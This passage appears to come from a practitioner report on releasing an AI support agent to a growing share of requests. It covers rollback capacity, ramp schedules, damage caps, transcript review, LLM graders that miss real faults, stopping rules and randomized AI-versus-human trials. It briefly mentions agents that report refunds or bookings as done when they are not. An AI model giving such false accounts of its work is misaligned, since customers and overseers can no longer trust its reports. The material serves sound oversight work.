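The share should not exceed what staff can absorb in a rollback. Suppose staff can do 10% more than usual for a few weeks by working overtime. If the service still employs enough people for 10,000 requests, it can roll back from any share. If it cuts staff to match the work the agent leaves them, the limit is much lower:

largest share the agent can finish = overtime ÷ (1 + overtime) = 0.10 ÷ 1.10 = 9.1%

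If staff can work 10% overtime, the agent can finish at most 9.1% of requests. Of every 10,000 requests, staff then normally handle about 9,090, and 10% more work lets them cover all 10,000 without the agent. With 20% overtime, the limit is 16.7%. Requests the agent escalates don't count toward the limit, because staff already work on them. With 10% overtime, an agent that escalates 30% of its requests could therefore be sent 13% of all requests.

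Suppose the agent finishes 30% of 10,000 weekly requests and the service has cut its staff to fit. The remaining staff can handle 7,000 requests a week, or 7,700 with overtime. After a rollback, 2,300 requests a week would go unanswered, and if hiring and training took eight weeks, the backlog would pass 18,000. At an error rate of 2%, the agent would make 60 serious errors a week. Many managers would accept those errors rather than leave 2,300 requests unanswered, so they would keep the agent running even though the routing rule allowed a rollback.

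LinkedIn sometimes pauses a rollout at about 75% of users to check that the new system can carry the load. A support service has to check that its human staff could still handle the load if the agent were withdrawn. To keep enough people available, it can postpone staff cuts until the planned increases in the agent's share are complete, or pay an outside contact centre. Both options reduce the savings that probably motivated using the agent, though staff with time to spare could read transcripts. Going back to an earlier version of the agent needs no extra people, but it doesn't help if both versions have the same fault.

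Weekly totals can also hide short-term staff shortages. Staff who could absorb 900 extra requests over a week may not be able to handle the share that arrives on a Monday morning.

### Planning the increases

Each week without errors lowers the upper bound on the agent's error rate, so the same harm budget allows more requests. After 250 requests without an error, the bound is 1.2%, and a budget of five errors allows 417 requests the next week. If those are also free of errors, the total is 667, the bound falls to 0.45%, and the agent can take 1,111 requests the week after.

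| Week | Agent requests if people read every transcript | Agent requests if people read at most 300 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 (2.5%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| 2 | 417 (4.2%) | 417 (4.2%) |
| 3 | 1,111 (11%) | 917 (9.2%) |
| 4 | 2,963 (30%) | 1,417 (14%) |

The left-hand ramp grows faster every week. The right-hand ramp grows by only 500 requests a week from week 2, because unread transcripts add no evidence. If one serious error had occurred in the first two weeks, the left-hand ramp would have been limited to about 700 requests in week 3, instead of 1,111. Both columns assume that errors come to light within the week. A service that had cut its staff would soon reach the 9.1% limit.

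Safety engineers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using safe operation so far to justify a larger roll-out while keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that their method calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. The reasoning is weakest for the first 250 requests, because only the service's own assumption of 2% supports them. The customers who send those requests bear the risk if the assumption is wrong.

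LinkedIn's ramp uses fixed steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Each day its software tests whether the harm at each next step would stay within the tolerance, and moves to the largest step that passes. If the evidence is unclear, it waits, but after seven days it recommends an increase anyway. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments under these rules. The software would have brought 71% of them to the 50% step in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took.

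Two of LinkedIn's choices would be wrong for an agent that can pay refunds. First, the software allows up to a 20% chance of increasing the share when the risk is above the tolerance, because LinkedIn can spot bad experiments quickly. The second is how it treats seven days without a clear answer, which may only mean that the share was too small to reveal rare serious errors.

### Letting an algorithm choose each step

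Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, replace the fixed steps with a calculation based on a risk budget:

1. The company sets a budget for the total loss and a tolerance, which is the chance it accepts of exceeding that budget during the whole release.
2. The algorithm divides the tolerance among the stages. With a tolerance of 5% and ten stages, each stage gets about 0.5%.
3. After each stage, it updates its estimates of the average outcome in the new and old arms, and of how uncertain those averages are. The loss is the difference between what happened to customers in the new arm and what would have happened to them in the old one. Nobody can observe the second part, so the algorithm infers it from the old arm.
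4. For a next group of m customers, it predicts the total loss so far and how far that total might vary.
5. It picks the largest m for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within that stage's allowance, up to half of all customers. If no group is small enough, it picks zero.

The prediction follows a normal distribution, so step 5 comes down to solving a quadratic equation.

In one set of simulations, each stage has 500 customers, outcomes have a variance of 10, the budget is 500 units of loss, and the algorithm starts with almost no knowledge. With ten stages and a 5% tolerance, the formula gives a first group of 13 customers, or 2.6% of the stage. If those 13 do as well on average as the other 487, the next group is about 200, or 40%.

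That leap may be reasonable for a measure such as time spent on a website, where 13 people give some idea of the average and nobody's result can be disastrous. It would be dangerous for serious errors. If the agent made a serious error on 1% of requests, there would be only a 12% chance of seeing one in 13 requests. A support service could use the algorithm for everyday losses, such as unresolved requests, and set a separate limit on the share using the rule of three.

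The budget ran out in about 1.2% of 5,000 simulated releases, below the permitted 5%, and the rate was similar for four different patterns of outcomes. The algorithm failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because it predicts the next stage from the earlier ones. An agent could get worse in this way if customers gradually learned to talk it into refunds.

Li and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. For privacy reasons, they simulated individual users from group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule by judgement, and it roughly matched the algorithm's schedule when the algorithm held back part of the budget for later. Holding back some of the budget also led to a faster ramp in simulations where the product was harmful at first and then improved. An agent is likely to follow this path if its developers correct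 it during the release.

Later work extends this approach. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) combines data from stages at 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% to correct for interference, which Li and colleagues assume does not occur. In a support service, interference through the shared staff should grow with the agent share, so comparing stages could reveal it. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies an error budget to what agents may do on their own. Their autonomy expands while budget remains, contracts towards human review as errors use it up, and stops expanding when it is gone. An error budget is easier to explain to a manager than a quadratic equation, but it reacts to errors only after they have been counted.

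Statistical methods also exist for canary tests whose results are checked repeatedly and whose outcomes are delayed. Changes in the requests during the ramp are harder to handle. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods for models under such change have received little formal study, and that the new version may itself have been trained on the corrupted data it was meant to handle.

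### When errors come together

The rule of three and the algorithm both assume that each request's outcome is independent of the last, but with support requests this is often false. If a courier goes on strike, hundreds of customers ask about late parcels, and an agent that misunderstands the compensation rule will answer them all incorrectly. Salako and Zhao list several causes of clustered failures in software, including runs of similar inputs, a first failure that corrupts the software's internal state, and conditions that grow more difficult.

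Error-free requests are weaker evidence of a low error rate when they are related to one another. If requests come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Then 600 error-free requests count as about 160, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.5% to nearly 2%. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence does little harm in some cases and a lot in others, depending on the pattern of failures and the assessor's prior beliefs.

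Errors with a shared cause come in clusters. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week of a wrong price list that causes serious errors in a fifth of the agent's 250 weekly requests. The average is five serious errors a week, exactly the number budgeted, but the service will typically see none for weeks and then 50 at once. It can reduce the damage by limiting how many requests on the same topic the agent takes in a day, and it should run the agent through a few busy or unusual periods before trusting a clean record.

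### When one action can exceed the whole budget

The main objection to relying on a small share is that it limits the number of requests the agent handles but not the harm each can do. Suppose an ordinary serious error costs £100 and happens on 2% of requests. For 250 requests, the expected loss is £500. If each request also carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the agent does something that costs £1 million, such as exporting the customer database to a stranger, the expected loss rises to £25,500, even though such an event has only a 2.5% chance of happening in those 250 requests. To show by the rule of three that it is rarer than one in 10,000, the service would need 30,000 requests without one, which would take 60 weeks at 500 a week.

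A small share still helps, because a full release to 10,000 requests would give a 63% chance of the disaster within a week. But cutting the share only makes the disaster less likely and doesn't reduce the loss, which would be £1 million whether the agent had 250 requests or 25.

LinkedIn's risk formula multiplies the size of a change's effect by the share of users who receive it. Below a certain share, further reductions no longer lower the calculated risk, so a very harmful feature fails the test even at a tiny share. This solves only part of the problem, because the formula relies on harm that has already shown up in the data and can't account for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

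The remedy is to limit the damage a single request can do. If the refund tool refuses anything over £50 and pays only once per request, the agent can't lose more than £12,500 in refunds on 250 requests, even if it gets every one wrong. This limit can be calculated without estimating the error rate, and it holds even when errors cluster. A daily cap on total refunds would lower it further. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists other limits for a canary, including which tools the agent may use, how many times it may call them, which data it may reach and how long it may run. For example, an agent that can open only the current customer's record can't leak the whole database. The paper also calls for an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop the canary.

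Limits on tools and caps on amounts don't prevent harmful advice. An agent with no tools can still tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. The service has to use the eligibility filter to keep such topics from the agent, or have a person approve the agent's answers on them.

Caps also limit what the service learns. After the agent has handled three thousand refunds of up to £50 without error, the service still knows little about how it would handle refunds of £500, where customers have more reason to lie and the rules are more complicated. When the service raises the cap, it should give the agent a small share of the larger refunds at first and increase that share gradually.

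## How a running split is monitored, and when it is stopped

Suppose the support service sends its agent 500 requests a week, 5% of all requests, and the agent makes a serious error on 1% of them. One week's five errors might be these:

- It tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the payment has failed.
- It refunds £45 for a parcel that did arrive.
- It gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat.
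- It forgets an address that the customer corrected three messages earlier and sends the replacement to the old one.
- It shows a customer somebody else's order.

### What each kind of monitoring misses

Automatic alarms track the agent's actions and failures, such as crashes, refused tool calls, escalations and refunds per hour, and can go off within minutes. An alarm could catch the exposed order if the software checks that each record the agent opens belongs to the customer in the chat. Catching the failed refund requires checking the payment system, because the transcript looks fine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between the transcript and the system's records, using the example of an agent that announces a flight booking when the database may hold no reservation. The wrong deadline sets off no alarm because the agent took no action in any system.

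Customer ratings are easy to collect but provide limited information. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Ratings can also miss mistakes that customers like or haven't noticed yet. The customer who got £45 for a parcel that arrived will probably give five stars, and the customer with the coat is happy until the shop refuses it.

Later outcomes, such as repeat contacts, complaints and reversed transactions, would probably reveal the coat, the failed refund and the wrong address. They are also the closest measures of what the service is meant to achieve. But they take days or weeks to appear, and sometimes longer. In one debt collection experiment, repayments still differed between the AI and human arms after a year.

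People who read transcripts could find all five errors if they had the payment records and the returns policy, but they rarely have time to read everything. A grader, a second language model that scores each transcript against written criteria, can read all 500 but makes mistakes. In the survey *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on human checking and 52% used model graders, often alongside human checking.

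Anthropic compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the layers miss different errors. If the agent takes a wrong deadline from an outdated help page, and the reviewers and the grader check its answer against the same page, they will all accept the wrong deadline.

### Which transcripts to read

If people read a random 20% of the 500 transcripts, each of the five errors has an 80% chance of going unread. They see one error on average, but have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing all five.

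Choosing transcripts by risk raises the chance of seeing at least one error without adding any reading. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations involve a refund, an address or a customer record, and four of the five errors are among them. If reviewers read 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 400, that chance rises to 98%.

Together, though, these 100 transcripts would on average give an error rate of 2.5% instead of 1%. The service can correct for this if it knows how likely it was to pick each conversation. In practice, reviewers also pick conversations because of complaints and hunches, and nobody knows how likely those picks were. A purely random sample avoids this problem and gives reviewers a chance to find faults that nobody thought to call risky, such as the wrong deadline. hamel.dev, a practitioner's website about testing AI products, likewise recommends combining a random baseline with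 targeted review.

The random sample has to build up over several weeks before it gives a reasonably precise estimate of the error rate. One error in 100 transcripts is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%. Four errors in 400 narrow the range to between 0.3% and 2.5%.

Reviewers also miss errors in transcripts they have read. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The first flagged 15 conversations and the second flagged nine, eight of which the first had also flagged. Of the eight conversations that only one of them flagged, seven had real defects, so the second reviewer found only eight or nine of at least 15 defective conversations. If the support service's reviewers caught 60% of the errors they read, their chance of finding at least one error in a random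 20% of transcripts would fall from 67% to 47%.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed its task. That is a simpler judgement than spotting a wrong refund in a long conversation.

### Checking a grader against people

To check a grader, people label a sample of conversations as good or bad without seeing its verdicts. The service then works out what share of the good conversations the grader passes (q₁) and what share of the bad ones it fails (q₀). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the grader's overall pass rate:

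true share of good conversations = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Their example is a grader that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passed 78% of the support service's 500 conversations, the corrected figure would be (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%.

The correction adds its own uncertainty. If people had checked this grader by labelling 100 good and 100 bad conversations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 80% ± 10 percentage points. If they had instead ignored the grader and read 200 random conversations, the margin would be about ± 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that using a grader can give a more precise estimate than human labelling alone, but only for some combinations of the grader's error rates and the true score.

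A grader may be more useful for choosing which conversations people read. Suppose 5 of 500 conversations contain serious errors, and the grader flags 80% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers would then read about 29 transcripts, four with serious errors and about 25 without.

Human labels have to be reliable before a grader's scores can be trusted, so Gupta and colleagues at Nubank first require a minimum level of agreement between the people labeling. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

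A check on one version of the agent may not hold for the next, because the new version can make different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration between models by default. The service should label a new sample whenever the agent, the grader or the mix of requests changes.

### How well graders find real errors

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, report on graders at Meta. They score graders by taking the share of real faults flagged and subtracting the share of sound conversations flagged, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One set of graders had been in production for over a year when Meta first compared it with auditors' labels on live conversations, and it scored −0.02 on failures that were the agent's own fault.

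After repeated audits and revisions, the graders' score rose to 0.55. At that level, a rise of four percentage points in the true failure rate appears as a rise of about 2.2 points in the measured rate. On cases where the business had not supplied the necessary information, the graders' score rose from 0.30 to 0.69. Human reviewers working with the grader's help scored higher than the graders on the first measure (0.61) but lower on the second (0.55).

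The grader and people judged task completion more accurately together than either did alone. For one agent, the grader alone was correct 75.6% of the time, people alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. For another, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the gains could partly be due to chance. In their process, the first reviewer doesn't see the grader's verdict, and disagreements go to a stronger reviewer. They also audit a sample of the decisions.

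The ordering agent did worse. In 100 simulated conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check that could block a release flagged none. In an earlier batch, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to how the grader was connected to the blocking check. The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so it never used the notes. The grader also had no category for a mishandled basket or order confirmation, and it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". A correction formula can't help when a check flags nothing, because there is no signal to correct.

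Graders do better on narrower tasks. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a grader with human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases, judging both against an expert's labels. The grader beat the annotators on almost every measure. A summary can be compared directly with its source, whereas a grader watching an agent may have to track an order across nine messages and know what happened in other systems. For a live split, the evidence supports using graders to direct human reviewers' attention, but not as the only check.

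### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Each week, the service compares the share of requests that the agent and the staff resolve. If the two are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing again every week gives chance more opportunities. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk grows:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses 5% | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
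|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The right-hand column is a group-sequential limit. The service decides in advance how many times it will look at the results, and at each look it uses a stricter test than it would for a single look. Pocock's method uses the same significance level at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, the other common method, starts with an extremely strict level and ends close to 5%. For example, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial in intensive care, sets levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three looks. Using these levels raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560.

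### A worked stopping rule

Suppose the service plans five weekly looks at its cumulative results. Each week brings 500 agent requests and 9,500 staff requests, and staff resolve 80% of theirs. The service stops the agent if its resolution rate falls behind by more than:

limit = z × √[0.8 × 0.2 × (1/agent requests + 1/staff requests)]

For five looks, Pocock's z is 2.41. After one week the limit is 4.4 percentage points, and it shrinks as results accumulate:

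| After week | 5% test every week | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 4.4 points | 8.4 points |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

If the agent is 4 points behind after the first week and 3.3 points behind from then on, the uncorrected test stops the split in week 1, Pocock's rule in week 2 and O'Brien–Fleming's in week 3. Pocock's rule seems better for protecting customers because it stops the split sooner when the harm is moderate. A false alarm does little harm as long as staff can easily take the requests back, so a service could reasonably accept a 10% risk of one when deciding whether to stop. It should require stronger evidence before raising the agent's share.

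### Looking at any time

Managers with a live dashboard rarely keep to five looks. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes a test that lets managers look as often as they like. The test divides how well the results fit a range of real differences by how well they fit no difference. If there is no difference, this ratio averages 1 at every point, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The service can therefore stop the split as soon as the ratio reaches 20 and keep its false-alarm risk at or below 5%.

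In large samples, the ratio is approximately:

ratio = √[V ÷ (V + τ²)] × exp[τ²d² ÷ (2V(V + τ²))]

Here d is the observed difference, V is the variance of that difference, and τ is the typical size of difference the service expects. With τ set at 3 points, the ratio for the agent that is 3.3 points behind is about 6 after two weeks and 25 after three. The service would stop it in week 3, a week later than under Pocock's rule.

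The delay comes from allowing any number of checks on the results while the test runs. Johari and colleagues replayed more than 40,000 commercial experiments and found that their test sometimes needed two or three times as many observations as a fixed plan based on the right effect size. Their test was usually faster than a fixed plan whose guess at the effect size was off by 30% or 50%, and they consider such errors quite likely in practice. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built a related method into its testing software.

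A ramp complicates the guarantee, because the service changes the agent's share in response to the results. Johari and colleagues prove that their test still works in that case if the average success rate is known beforehand. They don't establish how many extra false alarms there might be if the rate has to be estimated.

### Several measures and groups

Watching several measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If the service tests five unrelated measures at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Testing each at 1% brings that chance below 5%, and Johari and colleagues show that this correction also works with their method.

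Subgroups need separate monitoring because an overall average can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose 20 of the 500 requests are in Spanish and the agent resolves half of them, compared with 80% of the rest. The overall rate falls by only 1.2 points, too little to cross any limit in the table. However, testing 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The service can instead choose a few groups to test in advance, such as each language and vulnerable customers, and treat surprising results in other groups as a reason to read more transcripts.

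### Errors that stop the agent at once

Some errors should stop the agent the first time they happen. If the agent shows one customer another's order, the service can switch off its access to orders, or the whole agent, without waiting for a significance test, because the fault may affect the next customer too. The service can then search the logs for similar cases before restarting.

The list of such errors must be short. If every serious error stopped the agent, an agent that made one in 1% of requests would be stopped in more than 99% of weeks with 500 requests. An error that occurs once in 10,000 requests would stop it in about 5% of such weeks. Serious errors outside the list can count towards the harm budget, and the statistical limits can cover ordinary unresolved requests.

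### Checking the split itself

A comparison between the arms is unreliable if the routing or logging is faulty. Suppose the service is set to assign 10% of 4,000 eligible requests to the agent, but its records show only 340 instead of about 400. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 600. Engineers call this a sample ratio mismatch, and *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment and lost data among its causes.

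The requests missing from the logs may be the ones that went worst. If the agent's software crashed on 60 of 400 requests before logging them, and the agent resolved 272 of the other 340, its success rate is 80% on the logged requests but 68% on all 400.

*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking the arm sizes at each stage of an experiment. A support service would check them at assignment, first reply and recorded outcome, so that a mismatch shows at which stage requests went missing. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a version of the check that can run continuously.

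With sticky assignment, the service should count each customer once, at first contact, rather than count every request. An agent that fails to solve problems gets more repeat contacts, so its share of requests can grow even when the routing works correctly.

Changing the agent's share of requests can also distort pooled results. Suppose the agent and staff both resolve 85% of their requests in an easy week, when the agent gets 5% of all requests, and 75% in a hard week, when it gets 20%. Pooling the two weeks gives a resolution rate of 77% for the agent and 80.4% for staff, although they did equally well in each week. The service should compare the two arms within each week and then combine the differences.

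### When results arrive after an increase

During a ramp, late outcomes make the agent look better than it is. Suppose 2% of its requests lead to a complaint exactly two weeks later, and it handles 250 requests in week 1, 500 in week 2 and 1,000 in week 3. Five complaints arrive in week 3, all about requests from week 1. Dividing them by week 3's 1,000 requests gives a rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true one. The staff's volume hardly changes, so their measured complaint rate is about right, and comparing the two rates favors the agent.

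The service can avoid this by counting each complaint in the week of the original request, but its latest complete results will then always be old. At the end of week 3, only the first 250 of the agent's 1,750 requests have had two full weeks for a complaint to arrive. Waiting for complete results before each increase is safest. A service that won't wait can at least limit how many requests with unknown outcomes build up.

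Stopping has a similar delay. Pocock notes that tumours could take weeks to respond to treatment, so more patients would join a trial before doctors could analyse the previous group. In a support service, complaints about the agent will keep arriving after a rollback, and the service should count them before deciding whether to restart.

### Who can stop the agent, and how they practise

Official guidance on this is still thin. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, sets out gaps and open questions and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. According to Mondaq's legal commentary on that report, *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, there are no validated methods or agreed metrics yet, even though the EU's AI Act introduces binding monitoring duties.

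Without a standard, it makes sense to let the shift supervisor stop the agent without asking anyone, but to require approval from someone more senior to restart it or raise its share of requests. When that share is small, a mistaken stop costs some overtime, while a faulty agent can keep paying out money until somebody finds the right manager. When the share is large, a full stop can overwhelm the staff, so the supervisor also needs to be able to stop only part of the agent's work, such as by switching off refunds or returning one topic to staff.

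Some stops can be automatic. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends connecting alarms directly to a rollback that restores the previous version within minutes. It also recommends triggering a rollback as a test before one is needed, because an untested procedure may not work.

When an agent and people split the work, a drill needs to test whether staff can cope without the agent, as well as whether the software can be restored. The service could set the agent's share to zero for an hour on a quiet afternoon, and later on a Monday morning, then check how long customers wait and what happens to open chats. It can test its monitoring at the same time by placing a few transcripts with known errors in the review queue. Luo and Gao describe Meta's use of unannounced test cases to measure its reviewers. Here, such cases would also show whether a reviewer's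 warning reaches the person who can stop the agent.

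## Experiments that assigned people at random to an AI or a human

As in an A/B test, random assignment gives the AI and the people the same mix of cases, so a difference in results beyond chance is due to who handled them. A two-arm experiment measures only the combined effect of all the ways the AI and the people handle cases differently. For example, an AI interviewer may differ from a recruiter by calling at once, asking every question on its list and introducing itself as a machine, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Researchers have run such experiments in hiring, debt collection and sales, with mixed results.

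### An AI interviews and people decide

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned the 67,056 that were eligible, with about 20% going to an interview with a human recruiter, 60% to an interview with an AI voice agent, and 20% to a choice between the two.

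The voice agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job. The experiment therefore compares two ways of collecting information for human decision-makers.

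| Share of all applications in the arm | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers (95% confidence interval about 5 to 16) and eight more people still employed a month later. Tinbergen Institute's *AI Automation of Job Interviews* (2025), a seminar abstract on the same experiment, reports a 16 to 18% gain in retention over periods of up to four months. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the hired workers were no less productive. In a survey of the firm's own recruiters, 48% had forecast lower retention and 61% had forecast lower-quality interviews.

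The retention figure is a share of all applications, so it rises whenever more people start work. Among those who started, 82% in both arms were still employed after a month (626 of 763 in the human arm and 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI arm). So the AI interviews led to more people starting work, and they were about as likely to stay as those in the human arm. That is still a good result for the firm, because if the extra offers had gone to weaker candidates, more of them would probably have left within the month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in staying among candidates who had accepted an offer and started the job, but in the paper that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

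The extra offers may be partly due to the AI covering more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters', and Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI collected more of the information that matters for hiring. Part of that gap probably arose because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. Speed may also have helped people reach their first day, because applicants could talk to the AI right after receiving the invitation and many had applied to other firms at the same time.

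Some of the extra offers may also have come from how recruiters judged the interviews, regardless of what applicants said in them. Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. Where the firm required scores, they gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 on a three-point scale, against 1.90 for their own. They also gave the interview less weight and the language test more weight when the AI had conducted the interview.

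The AI arm did better even though the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews and the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI in another 5%. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one, which offsets some of the time saved on interviewing.

In the choice arm, 78% of those who chose took the AI. The choice was partly about waiting, because the AI was available immediately. If applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the voice agent also made the follow-up call asking them to choose. Applicants who picked the AI scored lower on the language test than those who picked a recruiter (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6). A comparison based on applicants' own choices would therefore have been biased against the AI.

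According to the trial's registration, Jabarian and Henkel filed their plan for *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) on 6 March 2025, the day before the first applications in the sample. Filing a plan in advance makes it harder to choose flattering outcomes afterwards. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post and a five-year research partnership with the firm.

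### Analysis by assignment

In the hiring experiment, applicants who refused to talk to the AI still counted towards the AI arm. This is analysis by assignment, which keeps every case in the arm it was randomly assigned to, whatever happens next. It matters most when many people drop out.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first titled "Better Together", reports an experiment at the recruitment platform micro1, with which two of the paper's four authors are affiliated. Micro1 advertised a junior software job and randomly assigned 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants to a route that began with an AI interview and the other 8,957 to ordinary résumé screening. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only 25% of those invited completed it.

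Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of all candidates are keen and would pass a final interview 40% of the time, while the rest are half-hearted and would pass 10% of the time. The AI interview is useless, and only keen candidates finish it. An analysis by completion would compare the finishers, at 40%, with the whole ordinary arm, at 17.5%, and attribute a gain of 22.5 percentage points to the AI. An analysis by assignment would find 17.5% in both arms if the company still considered everyone. If the company rejected everyone who hadn't finished, the analysis would find that only 10% of the AI arm got through, because the company had lost good candidates.

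The platform's data suggest that applicants who finished the AI interview did differ from those who didn't. Aka and colleagues looked up the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants five months later. Of those who completed the AI interview and failed it, 21.1% listed a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who hadn't completed it. Failing the interview is very unlikely to have helped anyone find work, so those who completed it were probably looking harder for a job.

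Recruiters then picked 35 finalists from each arm, and hiring managers interviewed them without knowing which arm they came from. The pass rate was 54% in the AI arm and 34% in the ordinary arm. With so few finalists, the 95% confidence interval for that 20-point difference runs from about 3 points worse to 43 points better for the AI arm. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the difference to 26 points, which is statistically significant. Part of the difference could come from the AI arm's larger pool of candidates. Pool size alone produced a 4.5-point difference in one simulation and none in another.

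The result applies to the whole route. Recruiters in the AI arm could shortlist people who had skipped the interview, but in practice they ignored them. The finalists were therefore both better motivated and better documented, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. A second experiment at micro1 separated them by randomising whether the recruiter saw the AI's report on a candidate. With the report, 46% of finalists passed, compared with 29% without it. Motivation can't explain that difference, because all 1,108 candidates in the sample had completed the AI interview.

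The larger experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. Aka and colleagues describe the split as 70/30, but 25,536 out of 34,493 is 74%, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. They had removed 2,345 applications from people who applied more than once, but those removals would explain the gap only if about 2,100 of them came from the ordinary arm. The arms looked alike on nearly all recorded characteristics, and keeping one application per person barely changed the results, which is reassuring but doesn't explain the mismatch.

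The AI route also moved work onto the applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it cut recruiters' screening time from 160 to 82 hours, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours in interviews, or roughly 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved. A support service could miss a similar shift if it recorded how long staff spent on each request but not how long customers spent with the agent.

### An AI that asks people to pay

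In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI callers understood speech, answered questions, explained the consequences of default and tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. The lender's own rules created two comparisons.

The first comparison uses a threshold of 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay. The lender nearly always left debts at or below the threshold with AI callers permanently, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day at the latest. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is probably much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold should be due to the callers. This method, called regression discontinuity, works only if nothing else relevant changes at 300 yuan, and it gives little evidence about much larger debts.

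Just below the threshold, the AI collected less than people did at every point over the following year. The gap was widest about a month after the due date, at 9 yuan for every 100 yuan overdue, and was still around 5 yuan after a year. These amounts are in present value, which values later payments slightly less.

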